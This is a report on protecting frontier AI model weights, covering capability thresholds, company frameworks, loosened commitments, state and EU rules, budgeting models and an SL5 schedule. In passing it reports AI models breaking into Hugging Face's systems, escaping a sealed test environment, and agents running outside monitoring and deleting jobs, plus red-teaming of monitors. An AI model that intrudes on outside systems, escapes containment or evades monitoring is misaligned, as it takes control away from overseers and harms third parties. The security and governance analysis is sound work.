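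Eleven days later, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that each job could resume only after engineers had moved it to an environment that met the new requirements, and that safety research would move first. A threshold like this changes priorities inside a company by giving researchers a reason to help finish the security work, since their experiments can't resume until it is done.

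The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had immediately paused some of its research. OpenAI blamed both the threshold and the break-in for the later delays, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the threshold alone caused.

OpenAI was also still deciding what the standard should be. It wrote that it defined its stronger requirements in the weeks after the break-in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical model. A company can stop work at a threshold that has no written standard, but its security team won't know from the threshold what to build beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising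 the whole framework.

### How a threshold attracts money and staff

Anthropic's experience in 2024 and 2025 is a better example of preparing early. In October 2024 it described the security it planned, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The plan, which is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), covers 17 kinds of control, including temporary access to weights that another employee must approve, a list of approved software for staff computers, and fake weights to lure intruders. Many of the measures were already in place.

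Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. Its paper *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's latest model at the time, did not need them, but that the company expected a model to reach the threshold soon. The next model, Claude Opus 4, was the first it released under ASL-3. The forecast had given the security team a deadline about seven months after the plan was published, and a reason to ask other departments for help.

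In its public roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic says the policy acted as a "forcing function" for ASL-3, meaning that a public goal made people in different departments coordinate. This is plausible, but it is Anthropic's judgement of its own policy, and there is no similar company without a policy to compare it with.

Anthropic made a larger shift of staff in 2026 that no formal threshold had triggered. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

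Anthropic gave three reasons for its security spending: its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had outgrown the existing monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Its policy has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None covers hacking ability, so capability drove the spending through managers' judgement rather than the written rule. This is good evidence that a company can match its security effort to risk, but rather weak evidence that it needs thresholds to do so.

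### Four frameworks compared

Anthropic's current policy appears to be its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July. Anthropic lists its controls and the attackers it excludes in a separate risk report, which the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. This section uses the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the February 2025 edition of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and either company may have changed its policy since.

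| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage or automate research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, hacking, AI research and manipulation | High or critical risk from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons |
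| Attackers to stop | Criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies | None named in the August 2026 announcements | Those in RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the ability | None named |
| Controls | Ten, including two-person approval, output limits and hardware keys | Isolated jobs and networks, encrypted weights, monitoring | Those of the matching RAND level | Access for a small group; protection against hacking |
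| Limits | Excludes sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of unknown flaws | May loosen if a rival releases a dangerous model | Presented as recommendations | For critical risk, only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Internal safety and compliance councils | Senior managers |

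Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. The company recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that have greatly accelerated AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate a research team. But it offers these levels as advice to the whole field, arguing that one company's security does much less good if the others don't match it.

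Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for the industry at two of its thresholds. What a model can do can determine who would try to steal it. When a model helps people with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, Anthropic worries that individuals and small teams will misuse it, so it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. When a model can replace the few specialists able to create a new weapon, well-funded teams have a reason to steal it, so the security has to stop them. Companies that accept a credible common safety regime would not have to defend against each other.

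Anthropic's own promises are more modest. For models that help to create new weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses. For automated research, it plans security research projects and central records of all critical development work, and it will use AI to search those records for signs of theft or manipulation. An employee planning next year's security budget could therefore aim for either target, but the company plans to meet only the lower one.

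None of the four policies lets the security team decide on exceptions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models creating similar risks. The same officer must ensure that the policy gets enough resources, which at least makes one named person answerable for a shortage of money or staff.

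### Commitments that companies have loosened or postponed

In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 security standard came into force, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard was meant to stop. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safeguards, than through theft. It also said few employees could steal the weights.

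This argument is reasonable when applied to the number of people who would gain access, but weaker when applied to a single capable buyer, such as a terrorist group that pays one employee. The change reduced the work needed to meet the standard just as the standard took effect.

The February 2026 rewrite, Version 3, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

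Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it clearly leads in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will match them or wait until it can. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. These promises don't cover a close race against careless rivals, which is also when security work is most likely to lose out on resources.

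In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

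OpenAI had already added a similar condition, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Still, the leaders of two major developers can now cite a competitor's weak security when deciding how much to spend on their own.

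Postponing a security measure can be good prioritisation. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company moved its deadline for studying extreme security, including isolated networks, from 15 May to 30 September. The company needed the same people to strengthen its ordinary defences and expected more benefit from that work. RAND similarly advises finishing the lower security level first. By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated working environments but had put little effort into the accompanying physical security.

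Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of new weapons in May 2026 and its definition of automated research in July. One way to cross the research threshold is for automation to double the speed of AI progress. The July text clarifies that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. Anthropic excludes it because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may continue without speeding up.

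In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz predicts that a leading developer will change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act on an obvious danger even if no model has crossed a threshold. The hardening effort of April 2026 fits the second prediction. The first makes thresholds harder to plan around, because a security project tied to one may lose its deadline when the developer changes the definition.

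### What levels the companies have reached

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. The best outside estimate is still RAND's from 2024. It suggested that the leading developers had not fully reached SL3, but it is too old to describe their current defences.

According to the commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown flaws. If that is right, probably no company has reached SL4, the level that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend for models that automate research. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic. Anthropic's claims about what it can stop are harder to check, because it lists ten controls in the report but withholds its caveats on six and doesn't identify which six.

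The same report describes two incidents in places that the main controls did not cover, the kind of gap RAND warns about when it describes forgotten copies. In one, an employee's AI agents ran outside the monitoring system on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic noticed only after one of them had deleted a large number of jobs. In the other, contractors at outside suppliers used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to models they had no permission to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from a tip in April 2026 and that nobody took any weights.

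Independent testing has been narrow. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not asked for one by August. A third party also checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its security works.

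OpenAI did not place itself on RAND's scale in either of its August announcements. Its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic, which learned of the escape from OpenAI's disclosure. The escape was a containment failure, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI protects its weights from theft. It does show that a security standard for such models has to cover containment as well as keeping intruders out.

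### What the laws add

State laws in the US mostly turn company policies into public promises. The voluntary EU code of practice asks for specific security work.

| Rule | Applies from | Publish or report | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework; serious incidents within 15 days | Follow the framework; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | Register with the state |
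| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Published July 2025 | Send the framework and model reports to the AI Office | Set a security goal; carry out the listed measures or equivalents |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and then to do what they have described. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises to stop only amateur thieves could therefore comply more easily than one that promises to stop states and falls short.

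California's reporting duty also has a gap, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, and a thief may keep a stolen model for months before using it. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that a law should count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident. Regulators would then have the records of thefts they need to judge which controls work.

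New York's RAISE Act covers AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). For a company of that size, the fine is small compared with the cost of serious security work, so the publicity from a violation probably matters more.

Illinois's law may affect security teams the most. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first in any US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. A team that must show an auditor its access records in 2028 must start keeping them in 2027. But if auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company that follows a weak framework will pass.

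In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a chapter on security, to explain how its practices match the new California law and EU code. The company still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework, so its employees now have two documents to keep consistent.

Signatories to the EU code must name the attackers they intend to stop, taking account of their models' current and expected abilities. This ties security to capability, as the companies did themselves. The attackers named must include outside attackers who don't work for states, as well as insiders. Meta declined to sign the code. Anthropic signed, but it excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it intends to stop, which meets the requirement only if "insiders" can mean just the less capable ones.

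### Whether security can be ready in time

The argument for thresholds is that security effort should match risk. Strict security slows research and costs money, and a company that protected every model against foreign states would spend most of that money on models no state wants to steal. When a release is near, a security team can also point to a rule agreed in advance instead of arguing its case again. Smaller developers, whose models are years from any threshold, can reasonably spend less.

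The objection to this approach is that a capability can appear faster than anyone can build the security for it. OpenAI based its decision about Astra on test results from the preceding few days, and eleven days after the announcement much of the necessary work was still unfinished. The pause limited what the model could do in the meantime but didn't protect the weights already in storage. A thief could have taken them while engineers were still improving the protection, and OpenAI could not have recalled a stolen copy.

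Anthropic's own dates make the objection more serious. It thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. So the company may cross its most serious capability threshold before it finishes its current improvements, and well before it reaches SL4, the security level it recommends to everyone. Its policy would require it to stop only if it had a clear lead or if its rivals were already safe.

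Defenders of thresholds can reply that companies should act before a model reaches one, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements, might be sensible. Such early warnings work if abilities grow steadily. Mowshowitz estimates that the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases combined, so a warning based on the usual pace would have come too late. If a control takes 18 months to build and the warning comes six months before the model needs it, the model goes without that control for a year.

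A company can reduce this gap by starting the slowest work on a fixed date, whatever its latest tests show. It would sometimes pay for protection a year or two before it was needed, but that is a much smaller loss than the theft of a model that can help to make weapons. The company would still use thresholds for the purpose they suit best, which is deciding when it must stop using or releasing a model until its protection is good enough.

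## How a ranking becomes a budget

Ratings, security levels and capability thresholds help a developer decide which protections matter most. To set a budget, the developer also has to consider what each one costs. The most important protection may take so much staff time that the developer would be safer if it spent that time on several less important ones.

### Choosing by value per month of work

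In this invented example, a security team has ten engineer-months available this year (one engineer-month is one engineer working for one month) and can choose among four controls.

| Control | Cut in expected loss | Work needed | Cut per month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 10 months | $600,000 |
| B | $4 million | 4 months | $1 million |
| C | $3.5 million | 4 months | $875,000 |
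| D | $1 million | 2 months | $500,000 |

A team that starts with the largest benefit builds A, which uses all ten months and cuts expected loss by $6 million. A team that ranks by benefit per month builds B and C and has two months left. A ranks next but doesn't fit, so the team builds D. Together B, C and D cut expected loss by $8.5 million for the same amount of work.

Ranking controls by benefit per month can also fail, because half a control is often useless. With 14 engineer-months, the rule would again choose B, C and D and leave four months unused. A and B would fill the 14 months exactly and cut expected loss by $10 million. It is safer to compare every combination of whole controls, and four controls have only 16 combinations. The comparison also gives the team an argument for more staff, since four extra months would be worth $1.5 million.

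Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who has to choose what to pack under a weight limit. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) describes security spending this way and allows each control to be implemented at several levels. This is often realistic, since a team that can't afford two-person approval for every model might still afford it for the newest one.

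### When the benefits don't add up

The total of $8.5 million is right only if each control prevents as much loss alongside the others as it does alone. Suppose B and C both guard against stolen staff accounts, from which the company expects to lose $8 million a year. Alone, B would prevent $4 million of that loss and C would prevent $3.5 million, or about 44%. If they work independently, C prevents the same 44% of the $4 million that B leaves, which is $1.75 million. The total for B, C and D is then $6.75 million. If C stops only attacks that B would have stopped anyway, the total falls to $5 million and A becomes the best purchase.

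Other controls are more valuable in combination. Encrypting the weights achieves little if a thief can easily get the key, and there is no point in guarding the key if the weights are unencrypted. A team that estimated the value of each control on its own might reject both.

For this reason, *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* calculates the expected damage for a whole set of controls. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (2024) also compares combinations, using an example with four controls from NIST's catalogue. Together they require 18 units of effort, and the budget is 15. One control is mandatory, and the analyst can add up to two of the other three.

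Real catalogues are much larger. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) includes a case study of an organisation with 39 optional controls for managing access, some of which require others. They allow about 550 billion combinations, too many to check by hand. Software can discard combinations that exceed the budget or lack a prerequisite, but someone still has to estimate the benefit of the rest. A developer can reduce this work by grouping controls that block the same kind of attack and estimating the benefit of each group. RAND's security levels already provide groups, though they are rather large.

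### How much to spend in total

These examples take the budget as given. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how large it should be, and many later studies build on their model. It weighs the cost of extra security against the loss the company can expect to avoid. If v is the chance of a breach without extra spending, L is the loss from a breach, z is the extra spending and S(z) is the chance of a breach after that spending, the company should choose the z that maximises

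[v − S(z)]L − z.

The first part is the reduction in expected loss, and the second is the cost of achieving it. In the original model, L also includes the probability of an attack. The example below assumes an attack is certain.

Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $50 million, so its expected loss is $10 million. Suppose also that spending z million dollars on security reduces that chance, v, to S(z) = v/(2z + 1), which has diminishing returns and is one of the forms Gordon and Loeb studied.

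| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $10 million | – |
| $1 million | 6.7% | $3.33 million | $6.67 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $2 million | $1.33 million |
| $3 million | 2.9% | $1.43 million | $0.57 million |

The third million dollars of spending reduces expected loss by less than $1 million. The best amount to spend is where one more dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. If z is spending in millions of dollars, this happens when 20/(2z + 1)² = 1, so z is about 1.74. After spending $1.74 million, the developer still has a 4.5% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $2.24 million. It accepts that risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

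The $50 million is only the developer's own loss. If a thief could use the model to hurt other people, the total harm might be $500 million. The condition then becomes 200/(2z + 1)² = 1, and the best spending rises to about $6.57 million. Spending rises less than fourfold when the loss rises tenfold, because each extra million reduces the risk by less than the one before.

In the model, the weakest asset does not always deserve the most money. Gordon and Loeb describe a second form, S(z) = v^(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. In this form, very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one value of α, spending makes sense only if the chance of a breach is between roughly 10% and 70%. Their example of information too exposed to be worth protecting is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, when so many people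 know about the plan that it is nearly public. A training technique that hundreds of researchers already discuss may be in the same position.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns the model into a procedure that needs no calculus. A company estimates the value of each collection of information and its chance of a breach, then multiplies the two to get an expected loss. It adds spending in steps of $1 million for as long as each step reduces the expected loss by at least $1 million. In the paper's example of an appliance maker, a collection with an expected loss of $20 million gets $4 million of protection. Another, with an expected loss of $80 million, gets only $3 million, because the first few million are assumed to remove nearly all of its risk. These results depend heavily on the assumed effect of spending, and the paper acknowledges that there is "no absolute procedure" for determining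 it.

### The 37% limit

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their forms, the best spending is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. This is an upper limit, but people can easily mistake it for a recommended amount. In the $50 million example, the best spending is 17% of the expected loss, and a developer that spent the full 37% would waste about $900,000.

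The limit also requires that returns diminish smoothly from the first dollar and that no amount of money can remove the risk completely. The company must be risk-neutral, meaning that it regards a 1% chance of losing $100 million as just as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. It must also have enough security in place already that further measures have no fixed starting cost.

The last condition often fails for AI developers. Suppose the company in the example had to pay $3 million for a secure server room before any other spending could have an effect. The best total would then be $4.74 million, or 47% of the expected loss, and it would still be well worth paying.

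According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later proved that the limit holds for many other forms, but not all. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found cases that meet all the original conditions and justify spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. He starts with a threat that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. If the expected loss is $10 million and removing the threat would cost $10 million, the best investment can be about $5 million. He then adjusts the form slightly so that a little risk always remains, as Gordon and Loeb require. When he drops one technical requirement about smoothness, the share can approach 100%.

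These exceptions make the limit a poor reason to reject a budget. Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume either of the original forms matches a real company. The model's rule for when to stop spending is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the 37% figure.

### Attackers who respond and losses a company can't absorb

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, although attackers respond to what they find. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. With this attacker included, the original model recommends too little spending for a wide range of starting conditions, and a defender may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss. This version better fits a leading AI developer, whose most dangerous attackers choose their target deliberately.

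The original model also covers a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the company adjust its spending over time. In this version, each attack makes another more likely for a while, as can happen after somebody discovers a new flaw, and old defences gradually lose their value. In the simulations, a company that responds to each wave of attacks does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. A developer can apply this by keeping part of the year's security budget in reserve and including the upkeep of existing controls in its costs.

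It is reasonable to assume that a company is risk-neutral about a stolen customer list, but not about a loss that could bankrupt it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models companies that deploy AI, treats expected loss as a lower bound on what security risk costs an organisation with ordinary attitudes to risk. In its model, a company facing a severe enough loss does best by not deploying AI at all. Developers can also choose not to deploy, and delaying a model can be cheaper than securing it in a hurry.

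Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. The $500 million example therefore shows only which way harm to outsiders moves the answer. It can't be used to price the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What would a theft of weights cost?

An insurer can estimate the cost of car theft from thousands of claims, but nobody has similar records of model weight theft. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two leaks of leading models by 2024, far too few to give a yearly probability. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed or unreported, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that the probability is low.

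Callegaro and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost nearly $5 million in 2024, but that doesn't help much in estimating the loss from the theft of a model that cost hundreds of millions to develop. They also warn that there is too little public data on losses from cyberattacks in general.

A model's development cost is a poor measure of the loss from its theft, because the developer still has the model. The developer loses sales to people who use the copy, and perhaps its lead over a rival. If it would have replaced the model within six months anyway, that lead may be worth much less than the model cost to train. The harm to outsiders could be far greater than the developer's loss, and it depends on who the thief is and what they do with the model.

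A developer can still learn something from a bad estimate by working out what each mistake would cost. Suppose it doesn't know whether a theft would cost it $50 million or $500 million. If it plans for the lower figure and the higher one is right, its spending and expected losses total about $10.5 million more than if it had planned for the higher one. If it plans for the higher figure and the lower one is right, it wastes about $3.3 million. So the developer should plan for the higher figure unless the lower one is much more likely. This calculation assumes the developer knows how well its spending works, which is equally hard to estimate.

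Another approach is to find the break-even point for a single control. In the earlier example of four security jobs, the $2 million weight interface cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, so it would pay for itself within a year if a theft cost more than $50 million. Managers who cannot agree on an exact cost may still agree that it is above $50 million.

### Expert rankings in place of loss data

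Developers and funders can also ask experts to help rank projects. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) did this for the whole field of AI security, drawing on more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. They began with five interviews, which helped them list 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop then added ideas and scored every project for importance, and seven others scored the effort each would take. Researchers also searched for existing work on each project.

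The workshop participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ [effort × (existing efforts + 1)].

The last term shares the credit for a project equally among everyone working on it, including one newcomer. They published two separate top tens.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
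|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | Collection of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for imitating top-level attackers |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI could attack the systems it runs on |
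| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | Study of how AI abilities could affect society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Shared terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for key staff |

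Only information sharing and the framework for AI agents appear on both published lists, and this overlap comes partly from editing. Gekker and colleagues merged three proposals about information sharing, two from the importance list and one from the cost-effectiveness list, which moved the framework for agents up from eleventh place in importance. By the original scores, auditing is the only project in both top tens. It scored second-highest for cost-effectiveness, but the published cost-effectiveness list leaves it out.

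The lists differ so much because many of the most important projects are hard and already have people working on them. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance but only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The collection of resources scored 8.75 for importance, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores, but came first for cost-effectiveness with 2.29.

A developer shouldn't copy the second list into its budget. That list divides by the number of existing efforts, which makes sense for a charity that wants to fund neglected work. But a company whose weights sit unprotected in a server's memory needs confidential computing just as much if ten other groups are developing it, and their work may lower the price. The first list also includes several projects that no company can carry out, such as a national deterrence strategy.

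The exact ranks are fragile too. On the converted scale, one expert who changes a 4 to a 5 adds 90 points, which raises the average of 14 people by more than six points. First and tenth place in importance are less than 12 points apart, so two such changes could move a project from tenth place to first. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small, that they recruited through professional networks and that the scale may exaggerate extreme scores.

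Some co-authors also have a financial interest in the results. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI companies. Lahav and Nevo co-founded it and own shares in it. The paper states that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, including those on auditing, standards, partnerships and imitating attackers. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, the subject of one of the paper's four themes.

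To offset these interests, RAND had the paper reviewed by people with no financial stake in the outcome. The reviewers received the full disclosure and had to consider whether the method could favour the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a serious safeguard against biased reasoning, but reviewers can't change who took part or rerun the scoring. The lists show no obvious bias towards those companies. Specifications for imitating attackers, which Irregular could use, rank second for cost-effectiveness, but Gekker and colleagues left auditing, another Irregular service, off the same list despite its high score.

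### Who should pay to protect outsiders?

In the $500 million example, raising spending from $1.74 million to $6.57 million costs the developer an extra $4.8 million. Its own expected loss falls by only $1.5 million, while everyone else's falls by $13.8 million. Society gains, but the developer ends up $3.3 million worse off. A manager may therefore fully understand the risk and still refuse the extra money.

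The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, made the same point about companies in general in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). Because outsiders bear part of the damage from cyberattacks, a company can rationally spend less on security than is best for society.

Competition discourages strict security, since a developer that pays for it may fall behind one that doesn't. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only security level 2 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, partly because stricter security would slow innovation.

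Gekker and colleagues argue that governments should share the cost of the strongest protection. They suggest grants, tax incentives, shared secure computing sites and promises to buy from developers that reach a given security level. Governments could also set minimum requirements for every developer or clarify who is liable after a breach.

Making the developer liable for harm to outsiders requires no public money. If the company in the example had to pay for all $500 million of harm, it would choose to spend $6.57 million. But victims would have to trace their injuries to a particular stolen model, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Minimum security requirements avoid both problems and stop careless rivals from gaining an advantage, although a regulator would have to set them using the same weak estimates of loss that companies have.

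Grants are harder to justify for ordinary protection. Taxpayers would be paying to reduce a risk that the company created and profits from, and the company may use the money for controls it would have bought anyway. In the example, a government that paid for the first $1.74 million would gain nothing. Public money makes more sense for what a company cannot buy at any price, such as counterintelligence against foreign spies, and for research and secure sites that several developers can use.

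## Which work has to start first

A developer can lose months by starting security work in the wrong order, even after agreeing a budget. As in the earlier example of four jobs, less important work may have to start first because more important work depends on it. The schedule also has to allow for each job's lead time, the time between starting the job and having a working result.

### A schedule for six jobs

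A hypothetical developer wants to make its model weights harder to steal and has six jobs to do. All the durations are illustrative.

| Job | Takes | Needs first | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start to finish by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every copy of the weights | 2 weeks | Nothing | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 22 |
| Settle who needs access | 2 weeks | The list | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 24 |
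| Move all copies to one store | 6 weeks | Access decisions | Week 4 | Week 10 | Week 26 |
| Remove direct human access | 8 weeks | The move | Week 10 | Week 18 | Week 32 |
| Set up monitoring | 4 weeks | The move | Week 10 | Week 14 | Week 36 |
| Get secure hardware | 40 weeks | Nothing | Week 0 | Week 40 | Week 0 |

The first four jobs must be done in order, and the last of them ends in week 18. The company can't decide who needs which copy of the model until it knows what copies exist, and it can't design the store until it knows who will use it. The list of copies has to include checkpoints, which engineers save during training so they can resume after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't cover access to checkpoints well enough.

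Work on monitoring can run alongside the last job in the chain, but only if different engineers do it. If the same engineers have to do both, whichever job they do second finishes in week 22.

The hardware order doesn't depend on any of the other jobs. The hardware arrives in week 40 if the company orders it at once, but in week 58 if the company finishes the chain first. Delaying the order saves almost nothing, because placing it might take a few days of staff time and the rest of the 40 weeks is waiting. If the hardware would cut expected loss by $3 million a year, the 18-week delay would add about $1 million in expected loss.

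Ranking the jobs by importance alone would not have shown which had to start first. Suppose the managers think removing direct access is the most important job and the hardware the least. They would put a job that can't start until week 10 first and order the hardware last. If they thought the hardware mattered most, they would order it on time, but only by luck, and listing the copies would probably still be near the bottom. Ranking by value per month of work doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes the engineers' time but not the supplier's.

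As the last column shows, the chain can run 22 weeks late without delaying the whole plan, but each week the supplier is late delays the plan by a week. Doubling the team that moves the copies would therefore not bring the final date forward. Using up the spare time would still be a mistake, because the chain starts protecting the weights in week 18 and the hardware provides no protection until week 40.

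### What SL5 requires years ahead

The strongest protection takes years to put in place. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for SL5, the RAND security level meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

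The first version, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as buildings, hardware and the ability to vet staff. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. A company would buy or build the slow parts now and leave the quick ones until it needed them.

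In the proposed design, a company develops and trains its models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", isolated sections where only tested and signed programs can run. Hardware limits each enclave's output, so the limit holds even if other defences fail. Researchers can try out new code in the wider network and work from an office in another city if it meets the same building rules.

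| Requirement | Why it needs an early start | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings, based on US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence | Builders should design the shielding into the structure | Whether a company can credibly certify its own building |
| AI chips that protect their data from the computers around them | Chipmakers must add the features before they finish the design | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
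| Five tiers of staff vetting, with two top-tier people always present in secure areas | The company needs a vetting programme and perhaps government help | Whether private vetting is good enough |
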